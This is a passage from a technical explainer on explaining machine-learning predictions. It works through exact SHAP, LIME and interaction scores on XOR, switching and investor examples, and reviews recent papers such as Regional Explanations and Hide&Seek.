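| Held at the instance's values | Still random | v(S) |
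|---|---|---|
| nothing | x1 and x2 | 1/2 |
| x1 = 1 | x2 | 1/2 |
| x2 = 0 | x1 | 1/2 |
| x1 = 1 and x2 = 0 | nothing | 1 |

At (1, 0), adding x1 first leaves the average output at 1/2, while adding it second raises the output from 1/2 to 1. The SHAP score for x1 is the average of these two changes, 0 and 1/2, which is 1/4, and x2 gets the same score. The scores add up to 1/2, the prediction minus the average output. Both scores are also 1/4 at (0, 1), and both are −1/4 at (0, 0) and (1, 1), where the output is 0.

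SHAP gives each XOR input a score of +1/4 or −1/4, although neither has an effect on its own. The common claim that the scores are zero is true only of the first step, when a bit joins the empty coalition. Shapley's formula gives that step half of the weight and gives the other half to the step at which the other bit is already fixed, where the whole effect appears. (In the unplugged lamp, by contrast, the switch's 1/8 came entirely from the first step.) The correlation is zero, and so are the coefficients in a LIME fit with equal weights. Averaging x1's signed SHAP scores over the data also gives zero, because +1/4 and −1/4 cancel, but averaging their absolute values, the usual basis for ranking features, gives 1/4.

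Conditional SHAP gives the same attributions as marginal SHAP here, even if the bits are correlated. Suppose each bit is still fair but x2 = 1 with probability q whenever x1 = 1. At (1, 0), the attributions sum to q under both versions, and each bit gets q/2 because both versions treat the two bits alike.

Fryer, Strümke and Nguyen (2020), in *Explaining the data or explaining a model?*, tested this case by training a classifier on 10,000 samples of two fair bits and their XOR. They used XGBoost, which adds up the outputs of many decision trees, and the model classified held-out data perfectly. SHAP gave each bit a score of 3.19. Four measures of dependence between a single bit and the output, including ordinary correlation, were 0, and XGBoost models given only one bit did no better than a model with no inputs.

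The 3.19 is probably in log-odds, the scale SHAP software usually uses for XGBoost classifiers. Two such scores add up to 6.38, which corresponds to a probability of about 99.8% and fits a highly confident classifier.

XGBoost's own importance measure, gain, did much worse. It gave one bit an importance of about 1 and the other about 0, and Fryer and colleagues note that the two could have been reversed. Gain scores an input by the improvement at the branches where the trees split on it. To compute XOR, a tree has to split on one bit, which improves nothing, and then on the other, which produces all the improvement. The bit lower in the tree therefore gets all the importance. In Shapley's terms, gain uses only one order of arrival, while SHAP averages over both.

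Bladen and colleagues did not use an XOR function in their simulations of CLIQUE. XOR would have been a poor test of their main claim, which is about inputs that cannot matter at some instances, because both XOR inputs matter at every instance. CLIQUE changes one input at a time and measures the increase in error, which gives each XOR bit a score of 1/2 at every instance. Both inputs of a lamp that is plugged in and switched on also score 1/2, so CLIQUE cannot distinguish XOR from AND at that instance.

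### A model without interaction can have the same scores

The SHAP scores of 1/4 and 1/4 do not show that the two bits act jointly. The model g = 1/2 + x1/2 − x2/2 has no interaction, but like XOR it outputs 1 at (1, 0) and has an average of 1/2. The shortcut for linear models gives ½·(1 − ½) = 1/4 for x1 and −½·(0 − ½) = 1/4 for x2. The two models would therefore have identical SHAP charts, even though they respond very differently to changes in the inputs.

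| Change to (1, 0) | XOR | g |
|---|---|---|
| none | 1 | 1 |
| flip x1 | 0 | 1/2 |
| flip x2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| flip both | 1 | 0 |

Someone trying to lower the output should change both inputs under g, but under XOR that would achieve nothing.

Scores for many rows are more informative than scores for one. Under g, every row with x1 = 1 has a score of +1/4 for x1. Under XOR, some of these rows have +1/4 and others −1/4, depending on x2. A plot of x1's scores against its values would show that the scores depend on something besides x1, but would not identify it. A person who receives an explanation of one decision has only one row, so they can't make this comparison.

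*Shapley Sets* (2023) gives an example that adds the joint effect of two inputs to the separate effect of a third. The model is f = X1 + 2·X2·X3, with three independent inputs that average zero, and the instance is (1, 1, 1). All three inputs score 1 under both marginal and conditional SHAP, although a change in X2 or X3 moves the output twice as much as the same change in X1. If X2 and X3 can only be −1 or 1, their product is XOR in another notation, because it depends only on whether they are equal. The paper proposes grouping X2 and X3 and giving the group one score, which here would be 2.

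The split also depends on the reference point, not just the model. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* compares the product x1·x2 at (1, 1) with its value at different reference points. Each input gets 1/2 when the reference is (0, 0), but x2 gets the full 1 when it is (1, 0), because x1 has the same value at both points. SHAP uses the data as its reference, so its split depends on how common each value is. In the XOR example, if x2 = 1 in 90% of cases and x1 is still equally likely to be 0 or 1, SHAP gives x1 a score of 0.05 and x2 a score of 0.45 at (1, 0), even though flipping either switch would turn the light off.

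### Interaction scores for pairs

A pairwise interaction score measures how much two inputs do together beyond what they do separately. For inputs i and j and a coalition T that contains neither, the joint effect is

Δ_ij(T) = v(T ∪ {i, j}) − v(T ∪ {i}) − v(T ∪ {j}) + v(T)

This is the change in v when i joins with j already present, minus the change when i joins without j. The Shapley interaction index averages it over all such coalitions:

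I_ij = Σ over T of  |T|! · (n − |T| − 2)! / (n − 1)!  ×  Δ_ij(T)

With two inputs, the only possible T is the empty coalition, and its weight is 1. At (1, 0) the scores are:

- XOR: 1 − 1/2 − 1/2 + 1/2 = 1/2
- g: 1 − 3/4 − 3/4 + 1/2 = 0
- AND: 0 − 1/2 − 0 + 1/4 = −1/4

The interaction score distinguishes XOR from g, although x1 has a SHAP score of 1/4 in both. With two inputs, an input's SHAP score is its effect on its own plus half of the interaction score. For x1, this is 0 + 1/4 in XOR and 1/4 + 0 in g. For the switch of the unplugged lamp, it is 1/4 − 1/8 = 1/8.

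When the staircase light is off, the same XOR model has an interaction score of −1/2. The negative sign means that this combination of inputs gives a lower output than their separate effects would suggest. It doesn't show that the two inputs generally work against each other.

Splitting the joint effect equally between the inputs is also open to argument. In *Aumann-SHAP*, Belahcen and Mussard (2026) explain a change from one set of input values to another, such as from a rejected loan application to an accepted one. They compute the effect of each input alone and each joint effect separately, then divide each joint effect according to how it builds up as the inputs move gradually from their old values to their new ones. For x1·x2² between (0, 0) and (1, 1), this gives x1 one third and x2 two thirds, instead of the usual half each. On a German credit dataset, the new division changed the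 ranking of the inputs in 17 of 138 cases.

The method gives the thirds in the limit of very small steps, so its convergence to them confirms the mathematics but doesn't show that this is the right division. The question hardly arises for XOR, because a bit has no intermediate values and the method returns the equal split.

### An XOR of three inputs

The XOR function extends to a light with three switches, which is on when an odd number of them are up. Each switch is again equally likely to be up or down, independently of the others. Aghilar, Fidanza and colleagues (2026) proved in *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions* that pairwise scores misrepresent this case.

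1. As long as at least one of the three bits is random, the output is 1 half of the time, whatever the others are. So v(S) = 1/2 unless S contains all three bits, and then v(S) is the prediction, 0 or 1.
2. Without the third bit, the joint effect of the first two is Δ_12(∅) = 1/2 − 1/2 − 1/2 + 1/2 = 0.
3. With the third bit present, it is Δ_12({3}) = f(x) − 1/2 − 1/2 + 1/2 = f(x) − 1/2, which is +1/2 or −1/2.
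4. The Shapley interaction index gives each of these two situations a weight of 1/2, so the pair scores +1/4 or −1/4.

Extra inputs that the model ignores do not alter the result. All three pairs get the same score, and a reader would naturally conclude that the model contains three pairwise interactions. It contains none, since any two of the bits tell one nothing about the output. (The SHAP scores are ±1/6 each, because only the last bit to arrive changes v.)

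Other interaction indices, such as Shapley–Taylor and Faith-SHAP, separate the effects of pairs from those of triples when computed up to triples, and they give each pair a score of zero. Aghilar and colleagues consider this a failure too, because the pair scores then don't reflect the effect at all. They conclude that a single number per pair cannot express how inputs interact.

That criticism of these indices seems too harsh, because zero correctly describes what each pair does by itself, and the same calculation gives the triple a score of ±1/2. The theorem is a good reason not to stop at pairs. People often do so for practical reasons, because 20 inputs have 190 pairs but 1,140 triples. The paper describes its result as an exact failure on one small example, not a universal impossibility.

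Its proposed alternative, Stochastic Hi-Fi, gives each input three numbers based on the model's error. The gain of an input is the drop in average error when it joins a coalition. Uniqueness is the smallest gain over all coalitions. Redundancy is the gain from joining the empty coalition minus the uniqueness. Synergy is the largest gain minus the gain from joining the empty coalition. In the three-way XOR, the average squared error is 1/2 until all three bits are present and 0 afterwards, so each bit has uniqueness 0, redundancy 0 and synergy 1/2.

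These numbers correctly show that a bit is useless without other bits, but they don't show how many others it needs, because the bits of a two-way XOR get the same three numbers. The word "synergy" can also mislead. When the lamp is unplugged, adding the switch first raises the average error from 1/4 to 1/2, a gain of −1/4, and adding it after the plug gives a gain of 0. The method therefore reports a synergy of 1/4 for a switch that has no effect on that lamp.

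Aghilar and colleagues trained small neural networks on a three-way XOR with one unused input. The three working inputs showed mostly synergy, and the unused one differed from them. On another synthetic dataset, with eight continuous inputs, the scores correlated with the true roles at 0.98 for uniqueness and 0.91 for pairwise synergy.

The paper reports that the method recovered up to 411 times as much of the interaction as the pairwise scores did. This is hard to reconcile with the theorem, under which the Shapley interaction index should be ±1/4 and the synergy 1/2, a ratio of only two. The discrepancy may arise because the comparison averages the pair scores with their signs, so positive and negative scores cancel.

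Joint effects also appeared in a real network, the early language model GPT-2. The inputs were ten of its attention heads, which are components that carry information between words. The task was to complete a sentence with the right one of two names, and the experiment measured all 1,024 coalitions of heads. One head had almost no effect when it joined first (−0.02) but had a synergy of 0.46, which a test that restored one head at a time would have missed.

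### The effect alone and the effect in context

Even with only two inputs, different kinds of interaction can have the same interaction score. Oh (2026), in *How do features act in an individual prediction?*, compares the AND gate at (1, 0) with an OR gate at (1, 1). OR outputs 1 if at least one input is 1, so its average is 3/4, and its interaction score is 1 − 1 − 1 + 3/4 = −1/4, the same as for AND. But in the OR gate x1 is unnecessary because x2 = 1 already makes the output 1, while in the AND gate x1 is useless because x2 = 0 keeps the output at 0.

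Oh's method, localized CBFI (case-based feature importance), evaluates the model on four inputs for each row of background data: the instance, the instance with feature i taken from the row, the row with feature i taken from the instance, and the row itself. Averages over many rows then give

- the standalone effect: the change when feature i of the instance goes into the background row
- the in-context effect: the change when feature i goes back into the rest of the instance
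- the effect of the rest: the change when all the other features of the instance go into the background row.

The interaction effect is the in-context effect minus the standalone effect. Rules then label the feature as inactive, standalone, amplified, redundant, gated or reversed. Exact calculation gives these results for x1 in the small models so far.

| Model and instance | SHAP | Standalone | In context | Rest | Label |
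|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XOR at (1, 0) | 1/4 | 0 | 1/2 | 0 | amplified |
| g at (1, 0) | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | standalone |
| AND at (1, 0) | 1/8 | 1/4 | 0 | −1/4 | gated |
| OR at (1, 1) | 1/8 | 1/4 | 0 | 1/4 | redundant |

With two inputs, the SHAP score is the average of the standalone and in-context effects. Reporting the two effects separately is enough to tell XOR from g. Telling AND from OR also requires the effect of the rest, because everything else about x1 is the same for both functions.

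Oh tested the method on eight functions with known structure, one of which was an XOR plus half of a third input. When the model was the true function itself, the method found the interacting pairs almost perfectly. On trained models, 86% to 91% of its top-ranked pairs were real, compared with 94% to 95% for an established Shapley interaction index. In a separate test of the labels, covering AND, OR and several other functions, the method was 86% to 88% accurate. Labels based only on the signs and sizes of Shapley scores were about 50% accurate and never distinguished "gated" from "redundant". When Oh applied the same labelling rules to Shapley scores and included the total score of the other features, accuracy rose to as much as 91%. The Shapley calculation therefore already contained the information, so Oh presents the labels as the main contribution, rather than the way of computing them.

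In random forests trained on four real datasets, between 45% and 57% of pairs of entries with nearly equal SHAP scores had different labels. In a model of medical insurance charges, the interaction effect of smoking averaged about +$7,200 for smokers with a body-mass index (BMI) of 30 or more and about −$8,800 for other smokers. As with the staircase switch, the sign of the interaction effect depended on another input, but smoking also had a large standalone effect.

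*Beyond feature attribution* (Oh, 2026), which seems to be an earlier version of this work, shows that an XOR test can prove little. It criticised SHAP for spreading importance over both XOR inputs, and it correctly reported a standalone effect below 0.01 using its own method. But it also reported that smoking had almost no standalone effect on insurance charges. The later paper traces that result to a rule that credited a feature with a standalone effect only if the feature alone matched the full model's accuracy. Few features could meet that standard, and an XOR input would fail it whether or not the method measured standalone effects correctly. Without the rule, the average size of smoking's standalone effect is about $7,800.

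## A model that switches between two formulas

Real models often treat different groups of cases differently. A lender's model might judge salaried applicants by their income and employer, and self-employed applicants by their turnover and tax returns. *Regional Explanations*, which Amoukou and Brunel presented at the NeurIPS conference in 2025, studies a small model of this kind:

f = x1 + x2 when x6 ≤ 0
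f = x3 + x4 when x6 > 0

The example has six independent features, each uniform between −1 and 1. The model never uses x5, and x6 determines which of the two sums it computes. When x6 is negative, the model uses x1 and x2, while x3 and x4 are locally irrelevant. SHAP still gives x3 and x4 credit, sometimes more than it gives x1 and x2.

### Exact scores

Every feature averages zero, so the average output is zero too. Suppose x6 is negative, and x3 joins a coalition. There are two cases:

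- If x6 is already in the coalition, the model uses x1 + x2, and x3 changes nothing.
- If x6 is still random, half of the inputs in the average use x3 + x4. Fixing x3 at its actual value instead of its average of zero changes the average output by x3/2.

x3 joins before x6 in half of all orders, so its score is ½ · x3/2 = x3/4. By the same reasoning, x1 changes the average output by x1 if x6 is already there and by x1/2 if it is not, so it scores ¾·x1. The scores of x2 and x4 follow the same pattern, and x5 scores zero. Since all the scores have to add up to the output, x1 + x2, the remainder goes to x6:

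x1 + x2 − ¾(x1 + x2) − ¼(x3 + x4) = ¼(x1 + x2 − x3 − x4)

At the instance (0.2, 0.2, 0.8, 0.8, 0, −0.5), the output is 0.2 + 0.2 = 0.4.

| Feature | Value | Role | SHAP score | Change in output if the feature rises by 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x1 | 0.2 | active | 0.15 | 0.1 |
| x2 | 0.2 | active | 0.15 | 0.1 |
| x3 | 0.8 | inactive | 0.20 | 0 |
| x4 | 0.8 | inactive | 0.20 | 0 |
| x5 | 0 | unused | 0 | 0 |
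| x6 | −0.5 | switch | −0.30 | 0 |

The scores correctly add up to 0.4, but x3 and x4 rank above the two inputs that produced the output. An inactive input outscores an active one whenever its value is more than three times as large in magnitude. For any such pair, this happens in one in six instances. Conditional SHAP gives the same scores because the features are independent.

The score of −0.3 for x6 is reasonable, because x6 selected the lower sum, and the output would have been 1.6 if x6 had been positive. The scores of x3 and x4 can be defended in the same way as the credit for the switch of an unplugged lamp, and they have the same drawback. Someone who did not yet know x6 would expect a higher output on learning that x3 is 0.8, but raising x3 further would not change the output.

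As in the AND gate, the misplaced credit grows as the other case becomes more common. If x6 is positive with probability p, then when x6 is negative, an inactive input's score is p/2 times its value and an active input's score is 1 − p/2 times its value. With p = 0.98, these factors are 0.49 and 0.51, so the explanation gives the other formula almost as much weight as the one the model applied.

LIME does even worse at this instance. Its default closeness weights give inputs with a negative x6 only 52% of the total weight. The value 0.2 falls in the third of LIME's four bins and 0.8 in the top one. With many samples, LIME gives x1 and x2 about 0.17 each, x3 and x4 about 0.48 each, and x6 about −0.03, according to the formula that Garreau and von Luxburg derived.

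Amoukou and Brunel also ran LIME on a version of the model with slopes of 0, 2, 0 and 5 for the first four features. They report non-zero coefficients for "X1" and "X3" at instances with a negative switch. These appear to be the features with slopes 2 and 5, because the caption of their plot calls the switch x5, which suggests that the labels count from zero. If the labels counted from one, LIME would be giving non-zero coefficients to features the model never uses, which would be a much worse failure. In a separate test on German credit data, they halved LIME's kernel width, and 20% of the coefficients changed sign.

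### The theorem for piecewise linear models

*Regional Explanations* generalises the calculation to any model that divides the input space into boxes and uses a separate linear formula in each one. In box k, feature i lies in an interval A_ik and has slope a_ik. If the features are independent, the Shapley value of feature l is the sum over all boxes of two terms:

- boundary term: ( 1[x_l in A_lk] / P(X_l in A_lk) − 1 ) × Σ over S of w(S)·v_k(S)
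- slope term: a_lk × ( x_l − E[X_l | X_l in A_lk] ) × Σ over S of w(S)·q_k(S)

Here 1[…] is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise, S ranges over the coalitions that exclude l, and w(S) is the usual Shapley weight. The part of v(S) that comes from box k is v_k(S). The last factor, q_k(S), is the probability that an input falls in box k when l and the features in S have the instance's values and the rest are random.

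The boundary term gives a feature credit for helping to decide which box applies, and is zero if the box places no limit on that feature. The slope term gives a feature credit for its part in the box's formula, in proportion to how often inputs land in that box during the averaging. A feature can therefore get credit from the formula of a box that does not contain the instance.

Only the box with x6 > 0 matters for x3. It places no limit on x3, so the boundary term is zero. The slope is 1 and the average of x3 is 0. The probability q is ½ for coalitions without x6 and 0 for coalitions with it, and coalitions without x6 have half of the total weight. The slope term is therefore x3 · ½ · ½ = x3/4, as before. For x6, both slopes are zero, so its whole score comes from the two boundary terms, ¼(x1 + x2) and −¼(x3 + x4).

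The theorem covers ordinary decision trees and trees with a linear model in each leaf. In an ordinary decision tree, the output is constant within each box, so only the boundary terms remain. Amoukou and Brunel also apply the conclusion to neural networks with piecewise linear units such as ReLU, which outputs its input if positive and zero otherwise. These networks divide the input space into regions where the output is linear, but the regions usually have slanted edges, so the formula for boxes does not apply directly. The same kind of averaging across regions presumably still happens.

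Exact SHAP gives a score of zero to a feature that has zero slope in every box and limits none of them, because both terms vanish, as they do for x5. The paper's wording makes its result sound stronger than it is, and a reader could easily conclude that exact SHAP gives credit to inputs the model never uses. The abstract says that a sound method should give no importance to features that neither influence the output nor depend statistically on features that do, and that both SHAP and LIME violate this principle. Its example is "features with zero coefficients in a linear model".

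In the theorem, a "globally irrelevant" feature is one that defines no boundary. x3 meets that definition, although it helps determine the output for half of all inputs. The violation is therefore local. SHAP gives credit to features that the model uses for some inputs but not for the one being explained.

### How R-LOCO scores a region

Amoukou and Brunel propose a different method, R-LOCO, based on an older global one called LOCO (Leave Out COvariates). LOCO measures how much worse predictions become without a feature. It trains one model on all the features and another on all except feature j, then compares their losses, for example their squared errors. The average increase over the whole dataset is the importance of feature j. (If another feature carries the same information, the second model can use it instead, and the increase may be close to zero.)

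In the switching model, LOCO gives 1/6 to each of x1 to x4, 0 to x5 and 1/3 to x6 under squared error. These averages mix both positions of the switch, so they cannot distinguish active inputs from inactive ones. R-LOCO takes averages over smaller groups of instances:

1. Train the full model and one further model for each omitted feature.
2. For every row of data, record how much the loss increases when each feature is left out. Each row now has a list of losses, one per feature.
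3. Cluster the rows by these lists, so that rows in the same cluster depend on similar features. The default is an algorithm called affinity propagation, which chooses the number of clusters itself.
4. Average the lists within each cluster. The result is the explanation for every row in it.
5. Assign a new instance to the cluster whose members are closest to it in the original feature values.

At the instance in the table, leaving out x1 means replacing it with its average. This changes the prediction from 0.4 to 0.2, which gives a squared error of 0.04. Leaving out x3 doesn't change the prediction. Without x6, the best guess is the average of the two sums, 1.0, which gives a squared error of 0.36. If the clustering perfectly separates negative from positive x6, the averages in the cluster are as follows.

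| | x1 | x2 | x3 | x4 | x5 | x6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| This instance's losses | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.36 |
| Average over its cluster | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1/3 |

Leaving one feature out and keeping the others removes the inactive inputs' false credit, since their loss was already zero before the clustering. CLIQUE, the score that Bladen and colleagues proposed, would therefore also give x3 and x4 zero, without any clusters. Averaging over a cluster makes the scores more stable, which matters when the models are imperfect, but it also hides differences between instances. For example, x1 would score 1/3 whether its value was 0.2 or 0.9, because R-LOCO describes the formula in use more than the particular case.

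In the method's last step, the paper defines a new instance's closeness to a cluster as the sum of its distances to all the cluster's members. Because this sum grows with the number of members, the rule as written would assign many new instances to the smallest cluster. The intended measure was probably the average distance.

A second theorem in *Regional Explanations* states that if a cluster lies entirely inside one box, its scores depend only on that box's formula. The theorem is stated for all features, but its proof covers only those that define no boundary. The theorem fails for x6, whose loss at every instance is ¼(x1 + x2 − x3 − x4)² and so depends on both formulas. The importance of a switch should depend on the formula it could switch to, so this failure is hardly a defect.

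### Tests with known formulas

Amoukou and Brunel tested the methods on three models with independent features and known active inputs. The first was the model that switches between two sums. The second switched between x1 + x2² + √|x3| and x4 + x5² + √|x6|, depending on the sign of x10. The third added two terms, each with its own switch. The first term was 3√3·x1·x2 or √3·x4·x5, depending on x3, and the second was 3·x6·x7 or x9·x10, depending on x8.

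For an instance with k active inputs, not counting any switches, the test took the k highest-scoring inputs and counted how many were active. The table shows average percentages over 50 runs, with true positives before the slash and false positives after it.

| Method | Switching sums | Switching curves | Switching products |
|---|---|---|---|
| R-LOCO | 97 / 3 | 86 / 14 | 67 / 33 |
| R-LOCO with the true regions as clusters | 100 / 0 | 100 / 0 | 94 / 6 |
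| R-LOCO with clusters based on feature values | 89 / 11 | 74 / 26 | 65 / 35 |
| LOCO | 50 / 50 | 50 / 50 | 50 / 50 |
| SHAP | 41 / 59 | 30 / 70 | 44 / 56 |
| LIME | 53 / 47 | 43 / 57 | 44 / 56 |

R-LOCO did well even though it used only inputs and outputs and had to fit its own models, while SHAP and LIME could query the true function. On average, it assigned each inactive input 2% to 3% of the total credit, compared with 6% to 12% for SHAP and LIME.

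SHAP's results are worse than its definition can fully explain. In the switching sums, the score of an active input has the same distribution as three times the score of an inactive one. Active inputs should therefore take more than half of the top places, and the exact formula gives them 80%, about twice the reported 41%. The same argument applies to the switching curves, where the reported figure is 30%. Ranking the scores by signed value instead of magnitude would lower the 80% to 47%, but the paper describes using absolute values. Until someone finds the cause of the gap, the derivation is better evidence that SHAP misplaces credit than the table, which probably exaggerates how often the misplaced credit changes the ranking.

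The comparison also favours R-LOCO by design. The comparison counts a feature as important when its slope is non-zero in the current region, and leaving out a single feature tests for almost exactly that. Raskutti and colleagues' objection to benchmarks that compare methods with different aims applies here too.

The correct answers are not known for real data, so Amoukou and Brunel set features to zero and measured how the error of an XGBoost model changed. If a method ranks features well, removing those it ranks highest should increase the error most, and removing those it ranks lowest should increase it least. They added two other regional methods to the comparison: FDT, which looks for regions where different explanation methods agree, and a version of SHAP that averages its scores within clusters.

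On the Diabetes dataset, R-LOCO beat every other method, FDT came second, and clustering the SHAP scores did not improve on ordinary SHAP. The SHAP result fits the derivation, because scores that already mix the two formulas are a poor basis for separating them. On the California housing data, R-LOCO was best for the top three features and the least important ones, while FDT was slightly better for the remaining important features.

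These tests score a feature highly if removing it increases the error, and R-LOCO ranks features by a similar quantity. Setting a value to zero also creates inputs unlike the data unless zero is an ordinary value in that column. No house in California is at latitude zero, for example, so the results depend on whether the columns were centred first. The tests show that R-LOCO can work on data with correlated features, but they provide little evidence about whether its scores describe individual predictions correctly.

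### When the clusters are wrong

If a fraction c of a cluster comes from the other side of the switch, x1's score in the switching sums drops from 1/3 to (1 − c)/3, and x3's rises from 0 to c/3. The ranking stays the same as long as most of the rows are in the right cluster, which helps explain the 97%.

Clustering errors matter more for the switching products. When these products are active, the average losses are 3 for x1 and x2, 1 for x6 and x7, 1/3 for x4 and x5, and 1/9 for x9 and x10. In a cluster where x9 and x10 are active and x1 and x2 are not, misplacing about 4% of the rows is enough to push x1 above x9. Rows whose active product is near zero are also hard to cluster, because the losses for both of its inputs are very small. R-LOCO was right 94% of the time with the true regions, so the drop to 67% comes mainly from the clusters. Changing the clustering algorithm to k-means did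 not help, as it scored between 57% and 64% with 2 to 20 clusters.

Clustering by losses did have a clear advantage in the switching sums. Amoukou and Brunel trained a small decision tree to predict each instance's cluster. For the clusters based on losses, the tree split first on x6 at zero, the true boundary. For the clusters based on feature values, it split first on x5, which the model ignores. Points spread evenly over a cube form no natural groups, so any clusters an algorithm finds there are largely accidental.

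The paper's reviewers suggested a case in which the losses also fail. The model is x2 · sign(x1), a continuous variant of XOR in which x1 determines whether the output rises or falls with x2. If either feature is left out, the best guess is zero and the loss is x2², whatever the sign of x1. The clustering therefore cannot detect the switch.

Adding the signed change in the prediction to each list of losses does not make the two regions easy to separate, although Amoukou and Brunel suggest it and conclude that it does. Each signed change equals the output itself, so the longer list still contains only the output and its square. For example, x1 = −1 with x2 = 0.5 and x1 = 1 with x2 = −0.5 are on opposite sides of the switch, but both give an output of −0.5 and the list (0.25, 0.25, −0.5, −0.5). Mixing the regions does not harm R-LOCO's unsigned scores here, because both inputs matter equally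 on both sides. But a user cannot learn from the clusters whether raising x2 would raise or lower the output.

Another option is to keep SHAP and change only its reference group. Herbinger, Laberge and colleagues (2026), in *GRANITE*, attribute disagreements between explanation methods mainly to how the methods treat interactions and dependence between features, and look for regions where both have little influence. In the switching sums, the obvious regions are the rows with a negative x6 and the rows with a positive x6. If SHAP draws its random values only from rows with a negative x6, the model reduces to x1 + x2, and the scores at the example instance are 0.2 for x1, 0.2 for x2 and 0 for every other input. The inactive inputs no longer get false credit, but x6 also scores zero, even though flipping its sign would raise the output from 0.4 to 1.6.

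### Benchmarks that include the switch

*Regional Explanations* excluded switching features, the inputs that decide which others are active, from the scoring in its tests. According to the paper, these features may also count as globally important, which could bias the results. Excluding them is a defensible way to test whether a method separates active from inactive inputs, but it means the tests could not have detected when a method missed the switch.

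In *Hide&Seek*, Ellinson, Afshar and Cripps (2026) used data with eleven independent, normally distributed features, where the sign of x11 determines which of two rules generates a yes/no label. They ran SHAP on XGBoost models and LIME on neural networks, all trained on 10,000 samples. For each instance, they selected a fixed number of top-ranked features and counted x11 as a correct selection. The case that switches between a sum of four squares and a sum of four other curves is the most informative, because both methods handle each rule well by itself.

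| Rule behind the label | SHAP: relevant features found | LIME: relevant features found |
|---|---|---|
| Four squares, no switch | 95% | 100% |
| Four other curves, no switch | 92% | 96% |
| x11 switches between the two | 72% | 51% |

Five of the eleven features, including the switch, are relevant at each instance, so choosing five at random would find 45% of them on average. LIME did only slightly better. A random forest, which ranked the features once for all instances, found 60%.

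The other two switching datasets use the product x1·x2 as one of their rules. Their results are harder to interpret because, even without a switch, SHAP found only 64% of the relevant features in the product, and LIME found 19%, about what random choice would give. In these datasets only three features are relevant when x11 is negative, so selecting five guarantees some errors. But when Ellinson and colleagues selected three, about a third of SHAP's choices and half of LIME's were still wrong.

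They also counted how often each method selected x11, the switch. In one run on each of the three switching datasets, SHAP selected it at 81% of instances and LIME at 18%, far below the 45% expected from random choice. LIME's low figure is plausible because its score for x11 is a difference between average outputs, and the two rules have similar averages. The two sums also had similar averages when x6 scored −0.03.

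When every pair of features had a correlation of 0.9, LIME's figure rose to 88%. LIME's sampling ignores correlation, so the change must come mainly from the trained networks, which LIME was now running on many inputs unlike their training data. The rise is therefore only weak evidence that LIME had become better at finding the switch.

Ellinson and colleagues' own method, Hide&Seek, trains one network to choose features and another to predict the label from them. It found 97% to 99% of the relevant features in the switching datasets and nearly always selected x11. INVASE, a similar but older method, missed x11 about half of the time because of what Ellinson and colleagues call information leakage. INVASE replaces unselected features with zero, so its two networks can learn to use a zero in x11 as a signal for one of the two formulas. The predictor can then apply the right formula even though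 the explanation marks x11 as not needed. Hide&Seek avoids this by replacing unselected features with random values from the data. All these figures measure agreement with the rule that generated the labels, but an XGBoost model or a neural network may have learned something slightly different.

Eisenberg, Berger and Lindenbaum (2026), in *Interpretable by Design Tabular Prediction via In-Context Local Linear Learning*, used the same three pairs of rules with a different model, TabICLv2, which makes predictions from labelled examples without training on each new dataset. They had each method select exactly as many features as were relevant. LIME found 52%, 64% and 71% of the relevant features, and SHAP found 53%, 62% and 69%. For the third pair, which switches between squares and other curves, LIME had found only 51% in the other benchmark. LIME's settings may explain some of the difference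 between 51% and 71%. In their tests on real data, Eisenberg and colleagues centred LIME's samples on the instance and did not use bins, which makes LIME more local than it is by default.

They count the gate x11 as relevant everywhere, but warn that its contribution may be small when all the inputs near an instance use the same rule. At x11 = −2, for example, the gate is locally null in Raskutti and colleagues' sense, so a low score may correctly describe the effect of small changes even though it counts as an error in the benchmark.

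## Small classifiers in which the deciding input scores zero

Suppose an investor can choose between a savings account and shares. The account returns 1 whatever the market does, while shares lose 5 in a bad year and gain 3 in a good one.

| | Bad year (x2 = 0) | Good year (x2 = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Shares (x1 = 0) | −5 | 3 |
| Account (x1 = 1) | 1 | 1 |

At the instance (1, 1), the investor has an account in a good year and earns 1. The account alone determines that return, yet SHAP gives the account a score of 0 and the good year a score of 1. As before, the two bits are independent and equally likely to be 0 or 1. *SHAP scores fail pervasively even when Lipschitz succeeds* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2024) presents the four outputs in a table, without the investor story.

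| Held at the instance's values | Still random | v(S) |
|---|---|---|
| nothing | x1 and x2 | 0 |
| x1 = 1 | x2 | 1 |
| x2 = 1 | x1 | 2 |
| x1 = 1 and x2 = 1 | nothing | 1 |

If x1 comes first, the average return rises from 0 to 1, because the account avoids the heavy losses on shares. If x1 comes second, the average falls from 2 to 1, because shares do better than the account in a good year. These changes, +1 and −1, average to 0. For x2 the changes are +2 and 0, which average to 1.

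An input can therefore score zero even though it has two large effects with opposite signs. Oh's method would show both effects, because it reports the input's effect alone separately from its effect in context.

LIME also ranks the year first. In the simplified version with weights r^m, the account scores (6r − 2)/(1 + r) and the good year scores 8r/(1 + r). At the default width for two columns, these scores are 1.1 and 3.1. The account ranks first by absolute value only if r is below 1/7. As r approaches 0, the scores tend to −2 and 0, which are the effects of changing one input at a time.

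Conditional SHAP gives the same scores as marginal SHAP because the bits are independent, but correlation would not restore the right order. Suppose each bit still equals 1 half of the time, but a fraction q of account holders are in a good year. The account scores 2q − 1 under marginal SHAP and 3q − 1.5 under conditional SHAP. At q = 0.6, the account scores 0.2 and 0.3, and the good year scores 1.2 and 1.1. The good year outranks the account under both methods for any q between 1/4 and 1.

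### Sets of inputs that guarantee the prediction

In *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability*, Huang and Marques-Silva (2023) judge SHAP by a standard from formal logic. A set of inputs is sufficient if holding them at the instance's values guarantees the prediction, whatever values the other inputs take. A sufficient set is minimal if removing any input would break the guarantee. An input is relevant if it belongs to at least one minimal sufficient set; otherwise it is irrelevant. For numerical outputs, the guarantee is that the output stays within a chosen tolerance of the prediction.

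For the investor, {x1} is sufficient and {x2} is not. The pair {x1, x2} is also sufficient, but it is not minimal because x1 is sufficient alone. So x1 is relevant and x2 is irrelevant, the reverse of what a reader would infer from the SHAP scores.

Equivalently, an input is relevant if it belongs to some minimal set of inputs that one could change to alter the prediction. If changing one input alone alters the prediction, that input is such a set by itself and is therefore relevant. So every irrelevant input is locally irrelevant.

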